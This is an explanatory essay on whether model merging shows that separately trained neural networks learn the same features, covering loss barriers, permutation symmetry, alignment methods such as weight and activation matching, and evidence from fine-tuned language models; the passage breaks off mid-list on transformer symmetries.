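# Does model merging show that neural networks learn the same features?

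## Weights, features and what it means to merge two networks

Model merging means combining the weights of two or more trained neural networks into one network, without a full new training run. The simplest method averages each weight in one network with the weight in the same position in the other. The merged network takes no more compute to run than a single network, and when the merge goes well it performs about as well as the original networks. Engineers mostly merge copies that they fine-tuned from one checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights). Independently trained networks, which start from different random weights, are harder to merge. Some can still be merged, usually after a researcher reorders the units of one to match the other.

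One explanation for such merges is that the two networks learned the same internal features. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024) build on this idea in *Deep Model Merging*, arguing that what merging reveals about learned representations could help researchers interpret models and make them more robust. Whether the explanation holds depends on what a feature is and how averaging weights affects it.

### Inside a network

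A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns its input z into σ(Wz + b), where σ is the nonlinear function, applied to each entry separately. The units between input and output are called hidden units, and the number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. Training sets the weights and biases, and the activations then depend on the input.

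Network A is a small example with a single input x, two hidden units and no biases. Its input weights are (1, −1), so its hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its output weights are also (1, −1), so it outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. For x = 3 the hidden activations are (3, 0), and for x = −3 they are (0, 3).

That pair of activations is the hidden layer's representation of the input. Khan and colleagues distinguish weight space from activation space. Weight space contains every possible setting of the weights, and network A is the single point (1, −1, 1, −1) in it. Activation space contains every possible pattern of activations. For network A it is two-dimensional, and each input maps to a point in it. Merging happens in weight space, while claims about features are about activation space, so an argument from merging to features has to show what a result about weights implies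 about activations.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either by one unit or by a direction across many units. In network A, the first unit alone represents how far x lies above zero. The two units together represent the absolute value of x, which is the sum of their activations. Taking this sum amounts to reading the layer along the direction (1, 1). Much interpretability research assumes that larger networks work this way throughout. Under this assumption, as stated in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a layer's activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present in the input.

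Single neurons are often poor candidates for features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and if intervening on it changes behaviour tied to both. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, often a direction, whose activation predicts a concept and which causally affects what the model does with that concept. They warn that a direction that meets both conditions may be only one of several ways the model represents the same concept.

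Researchers who work on merging tend to use the word "feature" more loosely. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) treats each row of the first weight matrix, and so each unit, as a single feature. Showing that two networks have well-matched units therefore doesn't show that they share features in the stricter sense.

### The loss barrier

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on some dataset, and training lowers it. The loss landscape assigns each point in weight space the loss of the network at that point. A basin is a low point of this landscape together with the bowl-shaped region around it. If two good networks are in the same basin, the loss should stay low along the straight line between them, and researchers test for this by measuring the loss at points along that line.

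For two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the points on the line are λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, with λ running from 0 to 1. The plain average is the midpoint, λ = 1/2. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the loss barrier as

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over λ of { L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1 − λ)L(θ₂)] }

where L is the loss. In words, it is the largest rise in loss along the line, above the weighted average of the two networks' own losses. Entezari and colleagues found that the value at the midpoint differed from the true maximum by less than 0.0001 in their experiments, so they reported the midpoint.

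Other papers define the barrier slightly differently. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the mean of the two endpoint losses from the highest loss on the line, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the loss of the worse endpoint. Suppose two networks have losses of 0.2 and 0.4. The loss along the line never exceeds 0.4, and it is furthest above the weighted average at the midpoint, where it is 0.35. The barrier is then 0.05 if we subtract the weighted average, 0.1 if we subtract the mean, and zero if we subtract the worse endpoint. The three definitions agree when both networks have the same loss, which is nearly the case in most experiments.

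Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is close to zero. Linear mode connectivity (LMC) is therefore a matter of degree and requires a cut-off. Frankle and colleagues, who measured classification error instead of loss, counted networks as connected if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points. They trained two copies of one network from the same random starting weights, changing only the order of the training images and the random distortions applied to them. LMC failed for every network except a small one that classifies handwritten digits, with the error between the two copies' weights rising to the level of random guessing. When the copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, shared the first 3% of training before they split, the barrier nearly disappeared.

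Loss can also change while accuracy stays the same, so a merged network with a high loss may still classify well. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Halving every logit leaves the picks unchanged but makes the classifier less confident, which changes the loss. Some papers therefore report an accuracy barrier as well, and others rescale the logits before measuring the loss.

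### Reordering the hidden units

Network B is network A with its two hidden units swapped, so its input and output weights are both (−1, 1). It computes −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which is again x. The two networks represent the same features and give the same output for every input, but their weight vectors, (1, −1, 1, −1) for A and (−1, 1, −1, 1) for B, are opposites. Averaging them gives a network whose weights are all zero and which outputs 0 for every input.

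At a fraction λ of the way along the line from A to B, each weight is A's weight multiplied by 1 − 2λ. The signal passes through two layers of weights, so the output is (1 − 2λ)²x. Take squared error as the loss, with x as the correct answer and inputs whose squares average 1. The loss is 0 at both ends, about 0.56 a quarter of the way along, and 1 at the midpoint. The barrier is therefore 1, even though both networks compute x exactly. Swapping B's units back turns it into A, and the average then computes x again.

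Hidden units can swap places without changing what the network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. This is called permutation symmetry, and it holds because the next layer sums its inputs, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. For a full layer, if P is a permutation matrix, which only shuffles entries, we can replace W and b with PW and Pb, and the next layer's matrix V with VPᵀ. Because σ acts on each entry separately, shuffling before it gives the same result as shuffling after it, so Pᵀ undoes the shuffle and the output is unchanged. Ainsworth and colleagues trace the observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen.

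A layer of d units has d! orderings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), and Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, multiplies these counts across the layers to get the number of equivalent versions of a network. Ainsworth and colleagues give about 10 to the power 3,498 versions for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and 10 to the power 55,109 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Only the random seed determines which version a training run reaches. The trouble with averaging extends beyond tiny examples. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), the line between two reordered versions of one trained network tends to cross a high barrier.

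A network can fail to average with a copy of itself whose neurons have been shuffled, so a failed average of two raw networks is very weak evidence that they learned different things. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks found by standard training, if they are wide enough, would show no barrier after a suitable reordering. Alignment algorithms search for that reordering.

ReLU networks have another symmetry besides permutation. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, network A still computes x if its input weights are (2, −2) and its output weights are (1/2, −1/2). Averaging these weights with A's original ones gives a network that computes 1.125x, a smaller error than the one from swapped units. Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside because standard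 training tends to produce balanced input and output weights, but is equally likely to produce any ordering of the units.

Some parts of a network allow much more freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that if two layers have no nonlinear function between them, any invertible matrix can be inserted there and cancelled by its inverse without changing the network's output. The same holds between the query and key weights in the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In both places, individual units have no privileged identity, so only directions can be compared.

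### Strong and weak directions

A weight matrix can also be described in terms of directions. It stretches or shrinks certain input directions, each by some factor, and sends each one to an output direction. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors and the factors are its singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −0.08) and (4, 0.06) sends the input (1, 0) to (3, 4), which has length 5, and the input (0, 1) to (−0.08, 0.06), which has length 0.1. These two outputs are at right angles, so the singular values are 5 and 0.1. The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero, so this one has rank 2. But because one singular value is 50 times the other, the output for most inputs lies close to a single direction. Researchers call such a matrix low-rank or approximately low-rank.

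Reordering the layer's units swaps the rows, which changes the strong output direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) but leaves the singular values at 5 and 0.1. Similarly, Khan and colleagues report that networks trained separately on similar data end up with similar distributions of singular values but different singular directions. The similar values show only that the matrices are about equally selective, not that they select the same things.

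### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An older and safer way to combine two networks is a logit ensemble, which runs both and averages their logits. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) presents the two operations side by side. The ensemble's logits for an input are (1 − λ) times A's logits plus λ times B's. The merged network's logits are the output of a single network whose weights are (1 − λ) times A's weights plus λ times B's. An ensemble of two takes twice as much compute to run, but it places no requirements on the networks' internals. The ensemble of networks A and B outputs x however their units are ordered, while the merged network outputs x for one ordering and 0 for the other. This sensitivity makes merging interesting as evidence, because the result depends on how the two networks are arranged inside as well as on what they output.

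A little algebra shows where the dependence comes from. Leave out the ReLU for a moment, and write W for each network's input weights and V for its output weights. The merged network multiplies the averages of both:

½(V_A + V_B) × ½(W_A + W_B) = ¼(V_A W_A + V_B W_B + V_A W_B + V_B W_A)

The first two terms are the networks' own computations, and an ensemble contains only those. In the last two, one network's output weights are applied to the other network's hidden units. Before B's units are reordered, the first two terms each equal 2 and the last two each equal −2, so the four sum to zero. Once B's units are reordered to match A's, all four terms equal 2, and the merged network computes exactly the same function as A.

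The cross terms can also be harmless because they are close to zero. The merged network then produces the ensemble's output at half strength, which doesn't change a classifier's predictions. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found something close to this. When they averaged very wide, independently trained networks without reordering the units, the merged network's logits pointed in almost the same direction as the ensemble's. A merge can therefore succeed either because the units of the two networks correspond or because their computations barely interact, and we can't tell which from the merged network's accuracy alone.

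## The argument from merging to common features, and which models can test it

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually ruins both. When the average works, something in the two networks must fit together, and common features are a natural candidate. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Researchers can merge independently trained networks after an alignment that leaves each network's own function unchanged.
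2. The alignment pairs units or directions that do the same job in both networks.
3. The merge works because of this pairing, and for no other reason.
4. The pairing reflects what the networks learned. It does not come merely from the freedom of the search, or from the low dimension of the weights and data.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim. The condition that the function stay unchanged rules out methods that retrain one network until it resembles the other, because retraining would create the similarity these methods are meant to detect.

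Premise 2 needs its own evidence because an alignment algorithm always returns a matching. Weight matching, for example, reorders one network's units to make the two networks' weights as similar as possible. It pairs every unit with one in the other network, even if no unit there does the same job.

Premise 3 is doubtful wherever merges succeed without any matching, as they did when Ito and colleagues averaged very wide networks without reordering their neurons.

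Premise 4 is the hardest to establish. The neurons in a wide layer can be ordered in so many ways that the best ordering could match the other network well by chance. And if all networks' weights lie near one small subspace regardless of the task, two networks will match for that reason alone.

### Same function, same subspace, same features

Even if all four premises hold, "the networks learned the same thing" can have three meanings. The weakest is that they compute the same function, giving similar outputs for the same inputs. A stronger one is that their layers span the same subspace, so weighted sums of activations can recover the same properties from either layer. The strongest is that their individual features correspond one to one.

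Two networks can compute the same function without sharing a subspace. Network A, from the previous section, computes x with the hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Network C also computes x for inputs between −2 and 2. Its first hidden unit computes ReLU(x + 5), its second has zero weights, and its output subtracts 5 from the first unit's activation. A's hidden layer represents the absolute value of x as the sum of its activations, but no weighted sum of C's activations can represent it, because C's only active unit increases linearly with x.

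Two layers can also span the same subspace without having the same units. Suppose one layer has units with values a and b, and another has units with values a + b and a − b. Any weighted sum of the units in one layer can also be written as a weighted sum of the units in the other, but no unit in one layer matches a unit in the other.

Networks A and C also merge rather well. Their plain average outputs x for positive inputs and 1.25x for negative ones, while the average of A and its own shuffled copy B always outputs 0. If the inputs lie symmetrically around zero, the squared error of the A and C average is about 3% of that of the A and B average. So two networks with different hidden features can merge far better than two networks with identical ones, and a low barrier by itself doesn't establish even the subspace conclusion.

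Reordering units tests for the strongest conclusion, since it can only pair one unit with one unit. Ainsworth and colleagues merged large, independently trained image classifiers this way, but proposed something closer to the subspace version. Their method still failed for thin networks, and they concluded that permutation symmetries are "a necessary piece, though not a complete picture". They hypothesise that linear maps relate the activations of separately trained networks, layer by layer, and that these maps need not be reorderings. They suggest that some of the suitable maps would be reorderings only in the limit of infinite width.

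### Who makes the argument

Khan and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. Their survey summarizes results from many merging papers as four claims about the loss landscape, each named after a property of "modes", the low points where training ends up.

*Mode convexity* is the claim that a trained network sits in a region where averages of good networks are also good. Part of the evidence comes from stochastic weight averaging, which averages checkpoints from a single training run. Khan and colleagues stress that networks in one such region still make predictions that differ enough for combining those predictions to improve accuracy. Two networks can therefore merge well while disagreeing on a fair number of inputs.

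*Mode determinism* is the claim that early training determines which region a network will end in, so copies that share much of their training end in the same region.

*Mode directedness* is the claim that directions within a region correspond to tasks. Subtracting a checkpoint's weights from those of a copy fine-tuned on some task gives a task vector. Adding this vector to the checkpoint improves performance on that task, and subtracting it makes performance worse. Most of a task vector also seems dispensable, since in some cases researchers could delete 90 to 99% of the fine-tuning changes and keep the performance.

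*Mode connectivity* is the claim that paths of low loss connect even networks in separate regions, and that these paths are often straight once we align the units.

Of these claims, only the one about mode connectivity directly concerns independently trained networks. The other three draw mainly on networks that share part of their training. Khan and colleagues note that in most of the weight-averaging studies they survey, the networks start from a single checkpoint.

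They are also cautious in moving from the landscape to features. If the landscape of a large network consists mostly of reordered versions of the same minimum, they write, then "model representations may generally be quite similar" whatever the starting weights. They expect the similarity to increase with size, which would explain why bigger models merge more easily. Elsewhere in the survey, though, they cite work in which networks with different starting weights learned functions with distinct properties. They offer common features as a plausible interpretation of the merging results, but leave open how much of the similarity is in individual features.

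Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging*, are more definite about the mechanism. They trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and reshaped each class's weights into an image, which they interpret as a template that the classifier compares with its input. They then merged a classifier for five classes with a classifier for five others, and attributed the result to the templates stored in both classifiers' weights. They extend this interpretation to deep networks, where the templates would be features.

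Their linear example can't carry much weight here, for a reason that their own algebra makes plain. For weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input x,

½(W₁ + W₂)x = ½(W₁x + W₂x)

so averaging the weights of two linear classifiers is exactly the same as averaging their outputs. Any two of them merge as well as they ensemble, whatever they have learned. There are no hidden units to align either, because the class labels determine which row of one matrix goes with which row of the other. The argument from merging only gets a grip once there are hidden layers whose order training leaves open.

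Wang and colleagues also give a reason for successful merging that doesn't involve common features. Averaging two independent sets of weights with equal variance halves the variance, and they argue that the smaller, smoother weights make predictions more stable. If this is part of why merges work, premise 3 is false as stated, although matching could still explain most of their success.

### The conjecture of a single basin

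For independently trained networks, the argument depends heavily on a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues. They propose that, for most wide networks, we can choose one ordering of the units in each network so that no barrier remains between any two networks. Most training runs would then lead to the same basin, apart from the order of the units. They don't specify how wide the networks must be, and they call the conjecture bold.

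They couldn't test the conjecture directly, because even with a single hidden layer, trying every ordering is practical only up to about 16 units, which have some 20 trillion orderings. Instead, they made artificial copies of one trained network by shuffling its units at random. The conjecture is true by construction for these copies, since undoing the shuffle removes the barrier. They then tested whether pairs of separately trained networks behave like pairs of shuffled copies.

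In their measurements, which cover more than 3,000 trained networks, the real and artificial pairs look very similar. In simpler networks, the barrier for both kinds of pair first rose and then fell as the layers got wider, and it rose sharply as layers were added.

They also searched for good orderings with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and keeps those that help. On two datasets of digit images, the search lowered the barrier a lot when run on two networks at a time, in some cases to zero, but barely helped when run on five at once. For VGG and ResNet, two families of deeper image classifiers, it found no useful ordering for real pairs or for shuffled copies. A perfect ordering exists for the copies, so the search can miss good orderings, and its failure on real pairs isn't evidence against the conjecture.

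It doesn't support the conjecture either. In the deep networks, the barriers of both real and artificial pairs stayed high, and two networks with nothing in common would presumably have a high barrier too. The simpler networks provide better evidence, because their real and artificial pairs have barriers that rise and fall together, but similar barrier heights still don't show that the right ordering exists.

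Entezari and colleagues proved one case, that of two networks with d inputs, a single hidden layer of h ReLU units, and random weights. With high probability, some reordering of one network's hidden units brings the output of the interpolated network close to the weighted average of the two networks' outputs. The gap is at most of order h^(−1/(2d+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Halving the bound takes 2^(2d+4) times as many units, which is 256 times as many for two inputs and 2^1572 times for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

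The networks in this theorem are untrained, which matters more for the argument about features. They have learned nothing, yet a reordering that lets them merge still exists, presumably because a wide enough random layer contains a close match for almost any unit. Premise 4 has to exclude this kind of match. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, have since studied two-layer networks trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. In these networks, the barrier that remains after reordering follows a double-descent curve as the layers widen, so more width doesn't always mean a lower barrier.

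*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) also distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the conjecture. In the weak form, every pair of networks has an ordering that connects them. In the strong form, each network has one ordering that connects it to all the others at once. Entezari and colleagues' wording implies the strong form, but the 2024 paper argues that the existing evidence supported only the weak one.

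I think this distinction matters for features. If all networks drew their features from one common set, then when a unit in one network matches a unit in a second, and that unit matches one in a third, the units in the first and third networks should also match. Orderings that work pair by pair don't guarantee this. Some evidence supports the strong form. Barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, and a single ordering can line up two training runs at each step of training.

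### What copies of one checkpoint inherit

Fine-tuned copies of one checkpoint avoid these difficulties. They start with the same features in the same positions, so engineers can average them without reordering their neurons. If fine-tuning leaves most of these features in place, the average will work. But the common features then come from one training run, so the merge is evidence that fine-tuning preserved them and doesn't show whether a separate run would have learned them.

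Frankle and colleagues split partly trained networks into two copies, and their results give an idea of how much training the copies must share. ResNet-20 needed 3% of its training before the split, which is near the low end. VGG-16 needed only 1.5%, but two large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much bigger image dataset, needed 16% (Inception-v3) and 20% (ResNet-50), measured on test images.

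Copies that split later have less time to drift apart, but that doesn't seem to explain this result. When Frankle and colleagues gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run after the split, the barriers hardly changed. Identical starting weights, which put the units in the same order, weren't enough to prevent barriers in the larger networks, so the copies must inherit something that early training produces.

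These results still give some support to the case for common features. When a ResNet-20 is copied 3% of the way through training, both copies still have a lot to learn, and they learn it separately in ways that remain compatible. This is evidence that training is consistent once its early outcome is fixed, but not that two networks would reach the same early outcome.

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) found a similar consistency in language models in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on various text datasets, subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights, and compared the directions of the differences. A clustering algorithm given only these directions grouped the models by dataset with 98% accuracy and by type of task with 90%. Differences in the amount of training data didn't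 explain the clusters.

Points between the models also performed well, even between models for quite different tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging whether a review is positive. But the test was fairly lenient, because Gueta and colleagues replaced the final classification layer and trained a new one on the target dataset before measuring the loss. The result therefore shows that the averaged network's representations are still useful, but not that the network works without a new final layer.

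Fine-tuned models have been found to be close together in weight space only if they started from the same base model. Similar data pushes weights in similar directions from the same checkpoint, but how a given direction changes behaviour depends on the checkpoint. If a second checkpoint had the same units in a different order, its weights would have to move in a different direction to produce the same change in behaviour.

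Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, measured how long this inheritance lasts. To detect whether one model descends from another, they matched the hidden units of two models by similarity and checked how often a unit's best match had the same position in the other model. If the models had independent starting weights, the positions should agree only by chance. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the architecture of Meta's language model Llama-7B. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word pieces), 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The positions in Llemma and Llama 2 still matched so strongly that the p-value was too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent.

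Fine-tuning can go on for hundreds of billions of tokens and still leave the positions of the units recognisable, so saying that the models trained separately for a long time is not a good reply to the inheritance objection.

Recent work also suggests that the starting checkpoint helps explain why some fine-tuned models merge better than others. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained 639 LoRA adapters (small low-rank updates to a model's weights), each of which corrected Llama-3.2-3B's wrong answer to one factual question. They merged each adapter with random sets of others and recorded how often the correction survived. The best predictor of survival was how close the original model had already been to the right answer. The size of the update and its largest singular value had rank correlations of only about 0.1 with survival. Similarly, across 81 broader tasks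 with a different base model, merging reduced performance less on tasks that the base model already did fairly well.

The corrections that survive merging best are those the checkpoint was already close to getting right. Rahamim and colleagues argue that mergeability is a property of the update itself, since the most robust corrections survived regardless of which others they were merged with. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) disputes this. It treats success as depending on both models and on the merging method, and reports that the same measured property can help under one method and hurt under another. If that is right, a successful merge between two fine-tuned models is even weaker evidence about the features of either.

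### Networks with no common history

That leaves independently trained networks as the proper test. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) note in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that researchers usually see linear mode connectivity between networks that share early training or have been aligned using their symmetries. Without either condition, they joined two independently trained image generators by a low-loss path that wasn't straight, and did the same with two small models that match images with captions.

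Such paths are much weaker evidence of common features than a successful average. To build one, Yao and colleagues move some layers of one network a short way towards the other, rescale the weights to make up for the variance lost in averaging, train until the loss is low again, and repeat. Since training lowers the loss at every point along the path, the path could exist even if the two networks had no features in common.

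Zhu and colleagues offer more direct evidence from a test that allows for reordered units. In Llama-type models, each hidden unit has two sets of input weights, called the gate and up projections, and multiplies their results. Zhu and colleagues matched the units of two models once by gate outputs and once by up outputs. If a unit has a true counterpart in the other model, both matchings should pair the two. The matchings agreed far more often than expected by chance for related models, but only about as often as expected by chance for the 141 unrelated pairs.

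This result is a fairly serious problem for the strongest conclusion, at least in language models of this type. Each layer has thousands of units, so even a small share of true counterparts should have shown up. The result is not evidence against common subspaces, because the test covers only individual units.

Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2, and replaced one layer's hidden units with twice as many new ones with random weights. They trained the new units to reproduce the old layer's outputs on random inputs, and repeated this for each of the 32 layers. The test still linked the retrained models to Llama 2. This suggests that training can find the same units again from a random start if the layer must compute the same function and the rest of the network stays fixed. Neither constraint applies to the hidden layers of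 two networks trained from scratch.

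## How independently trained networks are aligned and merged

Premise 1 requires an alignment that keeps each network's function intact and results in a low barrier. Any reordering of the hidden units keeps the function intact, but finding one that lowers the barrier is hard because a single layer of 512 units has 512! possible orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to search: comparing the units' activations, comparing their weights, or minimising the merged network's loss directly.

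### Matching activations

Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and records the activation of every unit in a given layer. For each pair of units, one from each network, the algorithm measures similarity by multiplying their activations on each input and adding up the products. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. This pairing also minimises the squared difference between the two networks' activations, because reordering the second network's units doesn't change the overall size of its activations.

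Suppose the layer has three units in each network, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Of the six possible matchings, the one that pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 has the highest total similarity, 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.0. We therefore reorder B's units as B2, B1, B3. This separates A1 and B1, the most similar pair, because keeping them together would give a total of at most 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.6. A3 and B3 are matched despite a similarity of only 0.4 because every unit must have a partner.

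Computer scientists call this the linear assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of units. A layer of 512 units therefore takes about a hundred million steps instead of 512! comparisons. Each layer can be matched separately because the layers don't affect each other's matching, and one pass through the training data provides all the activations.

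### Matching weights

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering π of network B that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's:

minimise ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖², which is the same as maximising θ_A · π(θ_B)

The two are equivalent because reordering B's weights doesn't change their overall size. Units with similar input and output weights probably compute similar things, so the pairing should tend to match units with the same function.

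With one hidden layer, this is again a linear assignment problem. With two hidden layers there are three weight matrices and two unknown reorderings, P₁ and P₂, and the quantity to maximise is

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩

where ⟨X, Y⟩ means multiplying the entries of X and Y position by position and adding up the products. The middle term contains both reorderings, because the matrix between the two hidden layers has its rows shuffled by one and its columns by the other. The best order for the first layer therefore depends on the order of the second, and vice versa. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard from two hidden layers upwards, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. They also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a total within a fixed factor of the best one (unless P = NP).

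The procedure avoids this problem by handling one layer at a time. If we hold every other layer's order fixed, the two terms that contain P₁ reduce to a single similarity table. Each entry is the similarity of two units' input weights plus the similarity of their output weights. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best order for that table. The procedure repeats this for the other layers in random order, cycling through them until nothing changes. It has to stop eventually because no step lowers the total and there are finitely many orderings.

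The procedure needs several rounds because reordering one layer changes the similarity tables of its neighbours. Suppose reordering the next layer raises the similarity of A2 and B2 in the table above from 0.3 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. Matching units with the same number now gives 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.1, which is higher than the previous best of 2.0, so the best order for this layer has changed. The procedure can also get stuck at a combination of orders that no single-layer change improves, even if a better combination exists.

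The procedure is fast and seems to work well. On a 2017-era graphics card, it took 3 seconds for a network with 512 units per layer and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. When Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network's units at random, the procedure recovered the exact shuffle in three or four rounds in the handful of cases they tried. This was a real advance over Entezari and colleagues' simulated annealing, which had found no useful ordering for shuffled copies of deep networks.

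### Minimising the merged network's loss

Unlike the first two methods, the third checks whether the merged network works. It searches for the reordering that gives the average of the two networks the lowest loss. Ordinary training can't do this directly because it makes small changes to numbers, and one reordering can't be gradually changed into another.

The straight-through estimator gets round the problem with an extra set of weights that can vary freely, which starts out equal to network A's. At each step, the algorithm:

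1. finds the reordering of B closest to the free weights, using the layer-by-layer procedure;
2. averages this reordered B with A and measures the loss on a batch of training data;
3. computes how the loss would change if the free weights themselves were in the average, and adjusts them accordingly.

As the free weights change, a different reordering of B eventually becomes the closest to them. The search starts from the weight-matching solution, which is already a good reordering. In Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, this method gave the lowest barriers of the three, but by a fairly small margin, and it required much more computation.

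The result is still an exact reordering, so it satisfies premise 1, but it is weaker evidence for premises 2 and 3. The search picks an ordering that makes the merge work, whereas weight matching doesn't use the loss, so a low barrier after weight matching is more surprising.

### Soft matching

Optimal transport relaxes the rule that each unit gets exactly one partner. It gives the units in each network equal mass, then moves B's mass onto A's units so that as little mass as possible moves between dissimilar units. A unit's mass can be split, so one unit of B may go partly to A1 and partly to A2. Singh and Jaggi used this method to merge networks in 2020. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, the activation-based version is the same as ordinary activation matching if the masses are equal and a term that encourages splitting is set to zero.

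Splitting units usually changes what the network computes. Network B from earlier has input weights −1 and 1. If we split both units evenly between the two positions, both positions get an input weight of 0, and the network outputs 0 for every input. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this problem in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. Soft matching often improved the merged network, but the aligned copy of a network no longer computed exactly what the original did. Such merges may be useful, but they don't satisfy premise 1.

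### What Git Re-Basin merged

Ainsworth and colleagues trained the two networks in each pair from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. All three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original.

Deeper image classifiers had to be much wider than usual to merge without a barrier. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in 10 classes, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 still had a barrier at their standard width. The barrier disappeared when ResNet-20 was 32 times as wide, which was the first merge of two independently trained ResNets without a barrier. For VGG-16, 4 times the standard width was enough, and a version 8 times as wide didn't fit in memory. The number of weights between two layers grows with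 the product of their widths, so a ResNet-20 that is 32 times as wide has about a thousand times as many weights.

The width requirement held up in 2026, when Kiss and colleagues applied the same weight matching to ResNet-20 and still found large barriers at 1 and 2 times the standard width. At 16 times the standard width, moving one network a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner raised its test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving it towards the unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points. Accuracy also fell when they moved it towards a copy of the aligned partner in which about half the weights, chosen at random, had been reflected to the opposite side of the first network's weights. Each weight in the copy is exactly as far from the first network's as the corresponding weight in the partner, so closeness alone doesn't produce the gain. The gain is small,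 but it is hard to explain unless the aligned networks have something useful in common.

On ImageNet, weight matching with ResNet-50 cut the barrier by 67%, and Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that a wider network would remove the rest. They also merged two ResNet-20s trained on different mixes of CIFAR-100 classes. One was trained on 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second on the reverse. The merged network had a lower loss on the full test data than either original, but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than an ensemble of the two.

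The barrier after matching is high early in training and falls gradually, which suggests that the networks become alike by learning. But which units match may also depend partly on where the units started. Ainsworth and colleagues mention concurrent work by Benzing and colleagues, who applied the reordering found at the end of training to the same networks' random starting weights and found that it connected those too.

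Merging after alignment is known to fail for thin networks, barely trained networks, VGG networks trained on MNIST (a much easier dataset than CIFAR-10), and simple MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate. It also fails for ConvNeXt, a newer family of image classifiers. Ainsworth and colleagues attribute this to ConvNeXt having few units that can be reordered freely. They also constructed a pair of tiny networks that no reordering can connect.

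### Transformers need more than reordering

In a transformer, each word piece or image patch has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. Since all layers share the stream, we have to align it with the same map in every layer.

That map can be a rotation, not only a reordering. Before a layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. The variant called RMSNorm only divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation doesn't change. We can therefore rotate the whole stream, as long as every layer that writes to it applies the rotation and every layer that reads from it applies the reverse. The other common variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean, but we can rewrite it as RMSNorm by moving the extra operations into the neighbouring weights.

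Theus and colleagues sort the symmetries of a network's components into four classes, each of which contains the one before:

- *Permutations* reorder units. They are all that smooth functions such as GELU allow, where GELU is a common alternative to ReLU.
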